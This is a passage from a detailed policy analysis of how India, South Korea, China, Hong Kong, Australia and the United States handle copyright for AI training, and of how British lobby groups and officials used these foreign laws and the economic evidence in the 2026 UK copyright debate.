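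- gaps in the training data could make models more biased and less accurate;
- small creators often do not know that they can opt out, and cannot check whether developers comply.

The last of these is a good reason to pay small creators automatically, but it does not explain why a novelist who understands the system and objects to AI should have to take part. The argument about gaps is stronger for languages with little text online than for English, because a few large refusals could remove much of the material available in those languages.

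The ban on refusals may also be incomplete. Elsewhere in the paper, DPIIT describes robots.txt as a popular "technological measure". If Indian courts treated it as a protection measure that developers must not bypass, website owners could use it to opt out.

### Who would pay, and how much?

The developer would pay royalties each year once it started earning money from a model. If it sold the model, the buyer would take over the obligation. A company that fine-tuned a model on other people's works would owe a separate royalty.

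The royalty would be a percentage of the developer's gross global revenue from the model, excluding taxes. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and either side could challenge it in court. Companies already selling models trained on copyright works would also have to pay, because otherwise only newcomers would bear the cost.

India's technology ministry wanted to exempt companies with low revenue from the royalty. Most of the committee thought this unnecessary because a company that earns little would owe little. But the royalty is based on revenue, not profit, so a startup with revenue would owe it even while losing money.

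DPIIT did not propose a rate and wrote only "N%". The following example uses an invented rate of 2%, the share of advertising revenue that Indian radio stations had to pay for music in an earlier case. Suppose that the London company earns £3 million a year from its model, £200,000 of it in India:

- 2% of £3 million is £60,000, whereas 2% of its Indian revenue would be only £4,000;
- if a quarter of its training material were its own or separately licensed, a proportional reduction would bring the royalty down to £45,000.

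Basing payments on global revenue is one of the plan's most questionable features. A developer that trained its model in California would object to paying India for copies it made in the United States. India could answer that payment is a condition of selling to Indians, which would make the licence a market-access rule. But if ten countries each charged 2% of global revenue, a developer would owe a total of 20%.

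### Who would receive the money?

A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties. Associations of rights holders would form it, and the Indian government would designate it. The UK government described it as a government agency, but the working paper does not propose one.

The collective would divide each payment between types of work, such as text and music, according to how much of each the developer had used. Developers would disclose this on a form, along with the general sources and nature of their data. One organisation for each type of work would then pay the owners. If a type of work had no such organisation, the collective would hold the money for three years and then move it to a welfare fund for creators in that field.

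The organisation would pay only owners who had registered their works, whether or not they were members. It could pay the same amount for every registered work or pay more for works with a higher market value. DPIIT illustrated the second method with a split of 60%, 30% and 10% between works of high, medium and low value. The table applies both methods to the London company's £45,000, assuming one million registered texts and no administrative costs.

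| Value of work | Number of works (invented) | Payment per work, equal shares | Payment per work, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 4.5p | 27p |
| Medium | 300,000 | 4.5p | 4.5p |
| Low | 600,000 | 4.5p | 0.75p |

A developer with £10 billion in revenue would pay £200 million at the same rate, or £200 for each of a million works. Creators' income would therefore depend mainly on the largest developers, most of which are foreign. The committee recognised that it might be hard to make foreign companies comply, so it did not propose to stop courts from issuing injunctions against them.

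Neither method of distribution measures whether a developer used a particular book. A registered author could therefore receive money for a novel that no developer copied, and unregistered authors get nothing even if developers copied their work. The committee accepted this imprecision because no known method can reliably calculate what one work contributes to a complex model.

### The industry's dissent and the government's delay

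Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted an exception for commercial data mining, with a machine-readable opt-out for open websites and contractual restrictions for everything else. The proposal is close to the EU's Article 4. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Nasscom objected that forced royalties would be a "tax on innovation". The committee replied that small creators might not be able to enforce an opt-out.

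The comparison with a tax is partly justified, because a developer that trained on a thousand protected books could owe the same percentage as one that trained on a million. Sharma (2025), in *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan*, reported that several large technology companies also thought the scheme would be difficult or impossible to run. Collecting a share of revenue is fairly simple for a company that sells only a chatbot, but much harder for a search engine that shows AI answers alongside advertisements, because someone has to decide how much of the advertising revenue comes from the model.

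In its *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, also preferred an opt-out, combined with commercial licences for private datasets. It argued that the government's "heavy-handed approach" would fail the creators it was meant to protect.

The consultation closed on 6 February 2026. The committee had promised a second paper that month, on who owns AI-generated works and who is liable when they infringe copyright. On 4 October, the Hindustan Times article *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared the paper. The compulsory licence remained a proposal.

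The Delhi High Court considered a claim by the news agency ANI against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes Justice Amit Bansal's ruling as the first in India to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing such models would be uneconomic if it required licences from many sources, and thought that an injunction would harm millions of users.

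The court's concern about the cost of negotiating many licences does not count against a blanket licence, although Thyagarajan presents the ruling as a disagreement with the working paper. That cost was one of the committee's reasons for proposing a single licence. Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) also stressed that the order is only interim and warned developers not to rely on it. If OpenAI wins, developers will have less reason to accept a royalty.

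### Would India's plan work in Britain?

India's plan resembles Britain's option 2, the broad exception, with compulsory payment added.

| | May a developer train without permission? | Can the owner refuse? | How is the owner paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British options 0 and 1 | Generally no | Yes | Negotiated licence |
| British option 2 | Yes | No | Only through charges for access |
| British option 3 | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | Yes, by opting out | Negotiated licence for works opted out |
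| India's proposal | Yes | No | Share of the developer's revenue |

In March 2026 the UK government called statutory licensing "untested" because it knew of no country that used it for AI training. Britain also had no precedent for a copyright levy. India already has statutory licences for cover versions of songs and for broadcasting, but its experience supports British caution. DPIIT acknowledged that setting broadcasting rates takes years and that most Indian collecting societies represent only some of the creators in their field.

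British copyright owners who can already sell licences would have the most to lose from a state-set royalty, because they could no longer refuse to license their work, which would weaken their bargaining position. The Publishers Association told the UK government that academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial data-mining licences in 2021. HarperCollins reportedly offered $5,000 a book for AI training, split equally between author and publisher. The record industry's BPI said that collective licensing of recordings pays only a fraction of the rates in direct deals.

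Individual writers and illustrators might do better under a compulsory scheme, since many told the government that they could not sell licences to AI companies. A voluntary collective licence could help them without removing their right to refuse. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency and organisations that represent authors and publishers are developing one for generative AI training. But developers would have little reason to buy it if they could train without a licence in another country.

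### South Korea

South Korea has a fair-use defence in Article 35-5 of its Copyright Act. Courts weigh four factors much like those in the United States, but a use must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. These conditions come from the three-step test, and they mean a Korean developer has to address an owner's interests even if its use is highly transformative.

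South Korea's culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission published a guide to generative AI in December 2023. The guide, which does not bind judges, left open whether training is fair use and advised developers to get permission first, for example by paying copyright owners. In January 2025 the broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued the internet company Naver for training its models on their news, which gave a Korean court the chance to address the fair use question.

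In December 2025 a draft action plan from South Korea's national AI strategy committee proposed letting developers use works first and pay the owners later. Like India's licence, this would replace owners' right to refuse with a right to payment. Creators' groups objected. In March 2026 the UK government still listed South Korea both as a fair-use country and as one developing its approach.

### China

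China regulates training through rules on AI services. Under Article 7 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, providers must use data and models from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property rights. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they work partly as a market-access rule. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there.

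The measures do not settle whether training infringes copyright. China's Copyright Law lists permitted uses, such as personal study and limited copying for scientific research, but commercial AI training is not one of them.

China's best-known rulings mostly concern what models produce. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned copyright in a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own creative judgment. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model itself.

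A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, is more useful to developers. A platform's users had fine-tuned models to produce the character, and the courts held the platform liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent infringement. But they suggested that training could be a fair use if the developer did not aim to reproduce a work's original expression and did not unreasonably harm its owner. This resembles Japan's test, although the courts were ruling on the platform's conduct and did not create a general exception.

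### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has its own copyright law, which derives from Britain's and has no exception for commercial data mining. In July 2024 its government began consulting on an exception that would cover AI training, with proposed conditions including lawful access and an opt-out for copyright owners. In February 2025, while Britain was still consulting on a very similar plan, the Hong Kong government told legislators that it intended to introduce the exception. Developers cannot rely on it until legislators amend the Copyright Ordinance.

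### If the example developer trains in these places

The table covers the case where the London company does all its collecting, scanning and training in the place shown. The company would have to leave out the 50,000 pirated books under the Indian and Hong Kong proposals, and would be wise to leave them out in South Korea and China too.

| Place | Works it could use without individual licences | Main condition or risk |
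|---|---|---|
| India, if the proposal became law | About 10.02 million, or 7.02 million if robots.txt counts as a protection measure | A share of its global revenue |
| South Korea | Possibly 10.02 million | A court may reject its fair-use defence |
| Mainland China | Few with any certainty | No statutory exception for commercial training |
| Hong Kong, if the proposal became law | Up to 7.02 million | Owners may opt out |

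## How did each side use foreign law to argue about competitiveness?

AI companies and creative businesses had been citing these foreign laws to ministers for more than a year when the British government published its decision in March 2026. Technology companies warned that investment would go to countries where developers could train AI models without licences. Creative businesses replied that Britain already competed very well in books, music, film and news, and that its copyright law was part of the reason.

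### The claim that Britain is falling behind

In the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, Matt Clifford warned that uncertainty over intellectual property was holding back innovation and that Britain was "falling behind". Later that year Onward, a centre-right think tank, published a paper on the same theme, though the views are its author's and not necessarily Onward's. The author called Britain an outlier among its competitors. Nobody trains a leading language model in the UK, and even Stability AI, a London company, has said it trains abroad. The author's preferred remedy was to extend section 29A, the exception for non-commercial research, to commercial text and data mining, as Japan and Singapore allow.

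OpenAI made a similar case to the UK government. It said it could invest in the United States because fair use and other exceptions protect AI development there, and that companies would need the same certainty in Britain before spending billions on infrastructure.

The ranking of countries in these arguments is broadly right. The example developer can use very few of its works without a licence in London, up to 7.02 million in Dublin and about 10.02 million in California, Tokyo or Singapore. But Onward was wrong to write that Japan and Singapore set no limits on training with publicly available information, and that fair use covers any publicly available data. A Japanese court can withhold the exception if training unreasonably harms the copyright owner, Singapore excludes material that a developer knows to be pirated, and American judges decide fair use case by case. "Certainty" is also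 an odd description of American law, since OpenAI was already defending itself against the New York Times when it praised that certainty.

Critics of the claim mostly accepted that developers train abroad but disputed the reason. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) records evidence from Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a body that certifies AI models whose developers had permission to use their training data. He said the largest technology companies had settled outside Britain before generative AI existed, for reasons unrelated to copyright. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, a research body, saw little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI companies based important operations elsewhere. Antony Walker of techUK disagreed and ranked copyright about equal with energy prices and access to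 capital.

Clifford's plan gave some support to both sides. He complained about copyright, but the Lords committee pointed out that he wrote little about it and far more about data centres and computing power.

Each side also cited an American authority on whether training is like reading. Onward argued that it is and quoted Judge Alsup, who had said it would be unthinkable to charge people each time they drew on a book they had read. The committee cited the US Copyright Office, which had written that the comparison "rests on a faulty premise", because people remember books imperfectly while developers make exact copies and analyse them almost instantly. Neither source binds a British court, and British law already treats storing a work as copying, whatever the purpose.

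### Matching the EU

techUK made a more modest argument. It told the UK government that some of its members saw option 3, the exception with an opt-out, as the "minimum bar necessary" for keeping Britain competitive with the EU and the rest of the world. The IP Federation wanted ministers to enact it without delay. Google supported a modified version, with robots.txt as the means of opting out and a separate exception for research.

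This argument is good for a company choosing between London and Dublin but poor for one choosing between London and California. Article 4 lets a company in Dublin use millions of web pages that it would have to license in London. Onward's paper accepted option 3 as second best but said it was unlikely to attract much investment, because training would still be cheaper and legally simpler elsewhere.

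Creative businesses answered that the EU was a bad model. Many doubted that copyright owners could opt out effectively, or that developers would respect their opt-outs. The European cases gave them some support, since judges in Hamburg, Amsterdam and Denmark had disagreed about whether an ordinary written notice counts as an opt-out. techUK itself conceded that several problems needed solving before an opt-out would work.

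### Training on British works abroad

The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, told the UK government that refusing an exception would not protect British creators. It argued that developers would train on British data whether or not the owners opted out, and the only difference would be that Britain missed "the economic upside".

This is largely true of training in California, where the law has no opt-out and a British novelist has to rely on American judges, but less true of training in the EU, where her opt-out has legal effect. Developers that obey robots.txt tend to obey it everywhere.

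However, if developers can already use British works abroad, a British exception gives most of them little reason to move. The UK government expected small firms, which find it harder to train overseas, to benefit more. Many of the startups that the coalition represents adapt existing models on smaller datasets. Even the broadest exception would help them only with material they could lawfully access, and specialist data is often not on the open web. The best case for an exception is therefore that it would let a startup use a few thousand pages of technical text in Britain, which has little to do with winning what the coalition called the "AI race".

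Some rights holders responded to the training of models abroad by proposing a market-access rule for every model sold in Britain. Onward's paper argued that this would breach the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, because copyright is territorial. It also predicted that developers would leave Britain, which makes up less than 4% of the world economy.

The treaty objection is weak because controlling what companies may sell at home is not the same as regulating copying abroad, and British law already applies a British test to imported books. The risk that companies would withdraw from the British market is more serious, at least under a rule requiring a licence for every work.

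### Would an opt-out leave enough data?

Several developers of general-purpose models told the UK government that they opposed option 3 because the exception would make little practical difference if opting out became easy. OpenAI also warned that if owners could withdraw works after a developer had collected them, every training run would need a new legal review, followed by removal and retraining.

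Other technology witnesses played down the importance of individual works. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that one work contributes "in effect, zero" to a large training collection. Google said that no particular work was necessary. A novelist could reasonably object that developers should then be able to do without her work.

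AI developers would answer that they need the collection as a whole, and that opt-outs would not remove works at random. News publishers, for example, produce accurate, current text and already block many crawlers. This is a fair reply, but it implies that news articles are valuable as a group even if any single article is not. It therefore supports a collective licence at least as well as it supports free use.

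### Exports and licences

Several witnesses from the creative industries told the Lords committee that British copyright law was the international "gold standard". The committee linked this to trade. Britain has a comparative advantage over the United States, France and Germany in creative exports, meaning it specialises in them more than those countries do. A publisher can sell American or German rights in a novel only because copyright protects it.

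But France and Germany also protect authors strongly, so copyright cannot explain Britain's lead over them. The English language probably accounts for some of it. Onward's author replied that creative output had kept growing in the United States, Japan and Singapore, where training rules are more permissive. That growth does not show that permissive rules are harmless, because those countries' industries might have grown faster without them. The author added that more than 40% of the value usually credited to Britain's creative industries comes from IT, software and computer services, which is a useful warning about the size of the sector.

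UK Music, which represents the British music industry, told the UK government that option 3 would cost millions in potential licence income, and that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". The Publishers Association cited a report that AI developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licences. It thought this share could grow if owners could enforce their rights more easily.

Onward's author expected almost no growth. AI companies compete fiercely, some give away basic versions of their chatbots, and none could trace the owners of billions of works. The author wrote that if Britain insisted on licences, developers would train elsewhere and pay nothing. The figure of 0.1% is consistent with either account, since it suggests both that developers could afford to pay much more and that they have seldom had to so far.

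Both sides agreed that developers would continue to buy access to private archives and specialist databases. The owner of a private archive can refuse access, so a copyright exception would do her less harm unless it also overrode her contracts, as Singapore's does. The owner of a blog or an open news site depends much more on the law for bargaining power. The growth of licensing is therefore weaker evidence about the open web than rights holders implied.

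The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, applied the same reasoning to research. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, had suggested an exception for all research and development before a product reaches the market. Google and Microsoft complained that universities and companies now work together so closely that commercial research is hard to separate from the rest. The association told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the obstacle to such partnerships was a "feature, not a bug", because it stopped companies from using a research dataset to avoid paying.

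The association's best point was that owners have the most bargaining power before a developer trains a model, because nobody can simply remove one publisher's articles afterwards. The proposal would have taken away their right to refuse at that stage. But the association's position also disadvantages British universities, whose EU counterparts are allowed to mine works in partnership with a business.

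### Are foreign exceptions as broad as developers claimed?

Many creative businesses also disputed the technology companies' account of foreign law. Several respondents told the UK government that it was wrong to call the American, Japanese and Singaporean rules broad, because they contained several restrictions. Rights holders argued that the four fair use factors ruled out much of what AI companies were already doing.

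They were right that these laws set conditions but less accurate about the effect, because a law can have several conditions and still permit nearly everything a developer wants to do. Japan's conditions would probably stop the example developer from using some commercial databases and pirated books, but not most of its web pages. In the United States, the first two judges to rule on training chatbots on books found it to be fair use.

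Some rights holders told the government that they would prefer American fair use to the EU's opt-out, though neither was their first choice. Developers were also asking for fair use, but the two groups expected American judges to reach opposite conclusions.

The rights holders had a sensible reason for their preference. Under Article 4 of the EU directive, an author who fails to opt out generally cannot object to training, however much the resulting model harms her sales. An American judge has to consider that harm when deciding whether the training was fair use. If the judge rejects that defence, the developer may owe damages for every registered book.

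Later rulings have partly supported this view. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival product. A British publisher whose competitor did the same would have a better claim under that ruling than under EU law, unless it had used the EU's opt-out. On the rulings so far, a novelist who objects to a general chatbot is still worse off in the United States. She cannot opt out there, and she has to prove harm, which the authors suing Meta failed to do.

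Copying section 107 into British law would not have given British creators the fixed damages that American creators can claim. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses the copying of books and magazines, told the Lords committee that British courts cannot award a fixed sum for each infringed work. Claimants normally recover their loss or the infringer's profit, although a judge may add more for flagrant infringement. Without fixed damages, few authors could afford to go to court to test the limits of a British version of fair use.

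### How option 3 lost both sides

The government had presented alignment with the EU as an advantage of Option 3 and as a compromise between the technology and creative industries. Technology companies that opposed the option said it was too strict compared with the law in the United States and Japan. Creative businesses argued that copyright owners could not rely on the EU's opt-out.

Developers expected too many opt-outs and creators expected too few, and both predictions could have come true for different works. A national newspaper has lawyers and engineers who can block crawlers, but an illustrator may have pictures on dozens of sites that she does not control. Developers might have lost access to the newspaper's articles while the illustrator lost her right to refuse the use of her pictures, and each side would then have had good reason to call the policy a failure.

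The UK government cited two complaints when it explained why it had dropped the plan. It reported that creators thought the opt-out impractical, and that some in the AI and research sectors thought the plan stricter than foreign rules and therefore unlikely to make Britain competitive. The second complaint was especially damaging because ministers were asking creators to accept a loss for the sake of AI investment, and some of the companies that might have invested said the plan would not attract that investment.

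The foreign comparisons were one of several reasons option 3 failed. Creators had also organised a large campaign, peers had fought the government for months over disclosure, and the economic evidence was thin. Only 3% of respondents supported the option, and because the technology sector wanted something broader, ministers had few allies when the creative industries attacked it.

### The Lords committee and the cost of delay

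The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 6 March 2026, twelve days before the government announced its decision. The committee called weakening a successful creative sector for speculative gains in AI a "poor bet". It wanted ministers to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out, require developers to disclose their training data, and support a licensing market. DESIblitz's *Our creative industries face a clear and present danger* quotes the chair, Baroness Keeley, describing the use of weaker copyright to attract American companies as "a race to the bottom".

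The committee wanted Britain to compete by becoming a home for AI companies that license their training data and open their models to scrutiny. Customers could then use those models without worrying about lawsuits. A film studio might pay extra for that assurance because it has to prove that it owns what it sells, but a shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries probably would not. The British developer would still have to recover licence costs that its American rival had never paid.

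The committee also argued that developers would not need a new exception if they believed that existing law covered their training. It concluded that they wanted to reduce their legal risk by weakening copyright, not to obtain a neutral clarification. This is probably correct for large commercial training, which current British law almost certainly forbids. But the argument does not hold in general, because a company may sincerely believe that its conduct is lawful and still want Parliament to confirm it before investing billions.

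Most of the committee's witnesses wanted a quick decision. Reema Selhi of DACS, which manages rights for visual artists, said her organisation had approached image-generation companies about buying licences, and many replied that they would wait for the result of the government's consultation. Her account is useful because it describes actual negotiations, although saying they would wait may have been a polite way to refuse. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association accused ministers of being "complicit" in creating uncertainty, which developers then exploited.

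Technology companies had their own objection to delay. Onward warned that if ministers did nothing, training AI models in Britain would remain too risky, and Meta told the committee that competitiveness depended on legal clarity. Both sides wanted ministers to decide soon, though they disagreed completely about what the decision should be.

A minority wanted ministers to take their time. Alina Trapova, a copyright lecturer at University College London, advised them to "slow down" and warned against regulating for its own sake. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre thought AI was changing so fast that hasty reform could backfire. Lisa Nandy, then culture secretary, told the committee that the government might "make a mess" if it rushed.

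The committee agreed that ministers should gather evidence but gave them 12 months to reach a final decision. It also asked them to state immediately that commercial developers in Britain should obtain licences. In *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report*, the British Copyright Council's policy director, Stephanie Reeves, called on the government to rule out any copyright exception "decisively".

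On 18 March 2026, the government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, but it did not permanently reject one. It was still studying a narrower exception and set no date for a final decision. An AI company that had told DACS to wait in 2025 could therefore still give the same answer.

### Publishers and the Anthropic settlement

In July 2026 British publishers also began citing the United States, which technology companies had held up as a model of freedom. After an American court approved Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, with its very large payment to authors, the publishers used it to press ministers for stronger rules.

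The example is powerful, but Anthropic was paying for piracy, and the judge had found that the training itself was fair use. The settlement is good evidence that fixed damages per book make developers pay for pirated copies. It does not show that American law requires licences for training.

It does support fixed damages, a narrower reform that the British debate has mostly neglected. If Parliament introduced them, an author could sue over a pirated copy made in Britain without proving how much money she had lost. They would not affect copies made abroad or settle whether developers should need permission to train on books they had bought.

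### Australia's changing example

British creators disputed the lessons of America and Japan, but their favourite example was Australia, where the Labor government ruled out a text and data mining exception on 26 October 2025. Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general, said this would give creators certainty. The government asked an advisory group to study a paid collective licence for AI, the copyright status of AI-generated material and a cheaper way to bring small claims.

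Several British organisations urged ministers to copy Australia's announcement. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition told the Lords committee that discussion in Australia had become much more productive once the government took a damaging reform "off the table". Witnesses from DACS and the Copyright Licensing Agency agreed that ruling out an exception would be the most effective way to help a licensing market grow.

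In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that Anthropic and other AI companies were offering billions in data centre investment and seeking an exemption that would let them train on Australian works. The governing party was split. OpenAI had made the same argument about competitiveness in Britain, but the offer in Australia was more specific. The investment is less dependent on the exemption than it sounds, because a company can run a finished model in an Australian data centre without training one there.

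Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, appeared to reject the offer on 15 July. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reported that he refused the companies' demands for free content. He said artists should control the use of their work in AI, including its "price and value", and that anything less was theft.

Two months later, a leak suggested that his ministers were considering a quite different policy, with ways to allow training on local content, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). In VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026), the MEAA, a union for journalists and performers, complained that creators might have to opt out. The union also criticised the government for meeting senior executives from OpenAI and Anthropic days after the leak.

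The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international group of creative organisations, wrote to Albanese on 2 November. It understood that he was considering statutory licences, extended collective licences and licensing quotas, but noted that the government had not published any draft law. An extended collective licence lets a body that represents many owners also license works by non-members, who can usually opt out. An earlier letter, from the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations, described reports of a "safe harbor" that would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a certain number of licences.

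The table compares these ideas with the copyright exception that Australia rejected. It shows how such schemes generally work, because the details of the Australian versions are unknown.

| Scheme | Can an owner refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Exception without payment | Only if it includes an opt-out | Nobody |
| Statutory licence | No | The state or a tribunal |
| Extended collective licence | Usually, by opting out | The collecting body and the developer |
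| Safe harbour with a fund or quota of deals | Reportedly, by opting out | The state for the fund, and the parties for each deal |

Under all four proposals, a developer could use at least some works without asking their owners. The News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories therefore called the proposals an exception "in all but name". That goes a little too far, because the proposals would make developers pay and the rejected exception would not have. A collective licence had also been on the government's agenda since October 2025. But the critics were right that most of the proposals are hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise in July, because an artist who can't refuse or negotiate doesn't control the price of her work.

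The letter's signatories also used foreign law much as British creators had. They told Albanese that an opt-out would put Australia out of step with the United States, which does not allow unlimited use of copyright works for training. They said the EU's experience showed that opt-outs do not work. Their point about the United States is true but incomplete, since American judges had approved some training without payment and American law has no opt-out.

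All 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter urging Australia not to adopt an opt-out (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). If Australia accepted an opt-out after ruling out an exception, British technology companies could cite it as proof that the policy was unavoidable, and British creators would lose their best example of a government that had refused.

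On 24 November, Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that a parliamentary inquiry had backed finding a new way to pay artists for the use of their work in AI training. The opposition Coalition supported a change, but the music industry still opposed any change. Support from both main parties makes legislation more likely, but the inquiry's recommendation does not bind the government, and an agreement to pay artists does not settle whether they may refuse to let their work be used. By early December there was no sign that Australia had chosen a scheme, published a bill or formally withdrawn its promise not to create an exception.

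## Does copyright law affect where AI is built and used?

Technology companies told ministers that a copyright exception would bring AI investment to Britain, and creative businesses warned that it would cost them income. The government assessed both predictions in March 2026 but could not quantify either. The evidence suggests that copyright is one of several reasons why companies train large models outside Britain. There is much less evidence that it affects how many British businesses use AI.

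### How the government compared the options

The UK government's *Copyright and AI Impact Assessment* (2026) recommends no option and does not estimate costs or benefits in pounds. Impact assessments usually include such estimates so that ministers can compare a policy with the alternatives. Officials thought the evidence and foreign law were changing too quickly to estimate the size of each effect, so they described only its likely direction. They promised a full assessment with any future bill.

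The UK government judged each option against two scenarios without reform. In the first, developers continue to train in countries with permissive copyright laws, creators cannot effectively block them, and few developers pay for works on the open web. In the second, court rulings, new foreign laws or better blocking tools lead developers to buy many more licences. Officials expected licensing of private and paywalled material to grow in both scenarios.

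| Option | If licensing stays limited | If licensing expands |
|---|---|---|
| 0: do nothing | Creators earn little from works on the open web | Creators earn more without any change in British law |
| 1: strengthen copyright | Could add a lot to licence income, and to developers' costs | Adds less to both, because developers already buy more licences |
| 2: broad exception | Small loss for creators; mainly helps developers that train in Britain | Larger loss for creators; Britain attracts more developers |
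| 3: exception with opt-out | Little effect on licence income or growth | More AI development, but possibly less licence income, depending on how many owners opt out |

A British exception would therefore attract the most AI investment when developers elsewhere have to buy more licences, but creators would also lose the most in that case. Combining the large investment from the second scenario with the small losses from the first would be misleading.

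In its briefing *AI and Copyright: Impact Assessment Approach*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby group, had similarly asked officials to measure costs and benefits in the same scenario. It argued that a copyright exception would affect where companies train models but would have no significant effect on licensing, because the training would otherwise happen abroad. This is reasonable as long as foreign law stays permissive. But in that case, the exception would only give a large developer the additional option of training in Britain, and the CCIA did not show how many would take it.

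American rulings since March have not settled which scenario is closer. An appeals court strengthened the case for licensing when it ruled against Ross Intelligence in September, but the dispute did not involve generative AI.

The assessment covers only the four options in the consultation. It leaves out the focused exception and the broad exception with compulsory payment, both of which the government kept for further study on the same day. Officials said they would have to develop such alternatives before assessing them.

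### What the headline sums measure

The assessment contains several very large figures, none of which measures the effect of copyright reform.

In 2024 the creative industries contributed £146 billion in gross value added (roughly, a sector's contribution to national income), nearly 6% of the British total. But £62 billion of this came from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes many AI companies. The other £84 billion included £24 billion from advertising and marketing and £24 billion from film, television, radio and photography. The creative industries grew by 60% between 2010 and 2024, compared with 24% for the whole economy, but the 60% also includes software, so it does not show how fast individual industries such as publishing grew.

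The £146 billion rightly includes software, since copyright protects computer programs too. But a software company may want a copyright exception that a record company opposes, so the full amount does not represent one side of the argument.

The AI sector contributed about £12 billion in 2024. It had just under 6,000 firms and 86,000 employees, and its output had more than doubled in a year under existing copyright law. The UK government projected that it could contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. Officials obtained this range by applying annual growth of 10% and 40% to the 2024 figure for six years:

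- £11.8 billion × 1.1⁶ = about £21 billion;
- £11.8 billion × 1.4⁶ = about £89 billion.

The projection's growth rates come from earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. It does not estimate how much of the growth depends on copyright. The AI sector also overlaps with the creative industries, so the £12 billion and £146 billion figures include some of the same companies.

The government estimates that the use of AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the whole economy in 2030. It based this range on an OECD estimate that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Businesses could get most of that benefit from imported models, which would remain available under options 0, 2 and 3. Only option 1, with its market-access rule, might put a large part of that benefit at risk.

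These totals cannot settle the argument because nobody has measured how much an exception would change them. Suppose an exception increased the gain from using AI by 1% and reduced the output of the creative industries, excluding software, by 1%. The economy would gain between £0.55 billion and £1.4 billion a year and lose about £0.84 billion. A small change in either percentage could turn a net gain into a net loss, or a net loss into a net gain.

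### Do countries with broad exceptions have more innovation?

The UK government cited research that links fair use to 5.25% higher spending on research and development. The figure comes from *R&D Spending and Patenting in the Technology Hardware Sector* (Palmedo, 2017), a working paper written before generative AI became widespread. The paper covers makers of computers, phones, semiconductors and other electronic equipment from 2000 to 2014. The government called them "technology and hardware firms", which sounds broader than the sample.

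Palmedo had at least 960 observations of company spending for each year. He counted seven countries as having fair use: the United States, Israel, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. He adjusted for each company's sales and number of employees, its home country's wealth, and other lasting differences between countries. About 26% of the observations came from American companies. When he left them out, the estimated effect rose to 6.16%, so the United States alone does not explain the result.

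His explanation was that a flexible copyright law lets companies sell devices that copy, store or share works in ways that legislators did not foresee. For example, digital television recorders reached Australia ten years later than the United States, and had fewer features because of copyright restrictions. This explanation did not involve training data, and a law that encourages companies to develop video recorders will not necessarily encourage them to train language models.

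The design has other weaknesses. Because he adjusted for lasting differences between countries, the estimate depends mainly on places that introduced fair use during the period, such as Singapore in 2006. Anything else that changed there at about the same time could have affected spending. He also classified companies by their home country, not by where they did their research, so research at an American chip maker's laboratory in Cambridge would count as American. The results for patents were weaker and not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. He acknowledged that other factors may matter more than fair use for both research and patents.

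Flynn and Palmedo's later study, *The User Rights Database* (2019), linked more open copyright exceptions to growth in high-technology industries and found no evidence that they reduced revenue in publishing and entertainment. This offers creators some reassurance about exceptions in general, but the study came out before chatbots and image generators could compete with the works they were trained on.

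The government also cited a study that does concern AI, *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* by Christian Peukert, a professor at the University of Lausanne. Peukert compared countries' AI research papers, open-source projects, patents and new companies, and found that countries with broader copyright exceptions did better on all four. Writing for CEPA, a think tank, he reported that permissive countries produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month than restrictive ones, after adjusting for income, population and research spending.

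However, Peukert put Britain in the permissive group with the United States and Japan, while the UK government counts it among the countries that give developers less room. Under his classification, the study offers little evidence of what Britain would gain from a new exception, because Britain is already in the group that does well.

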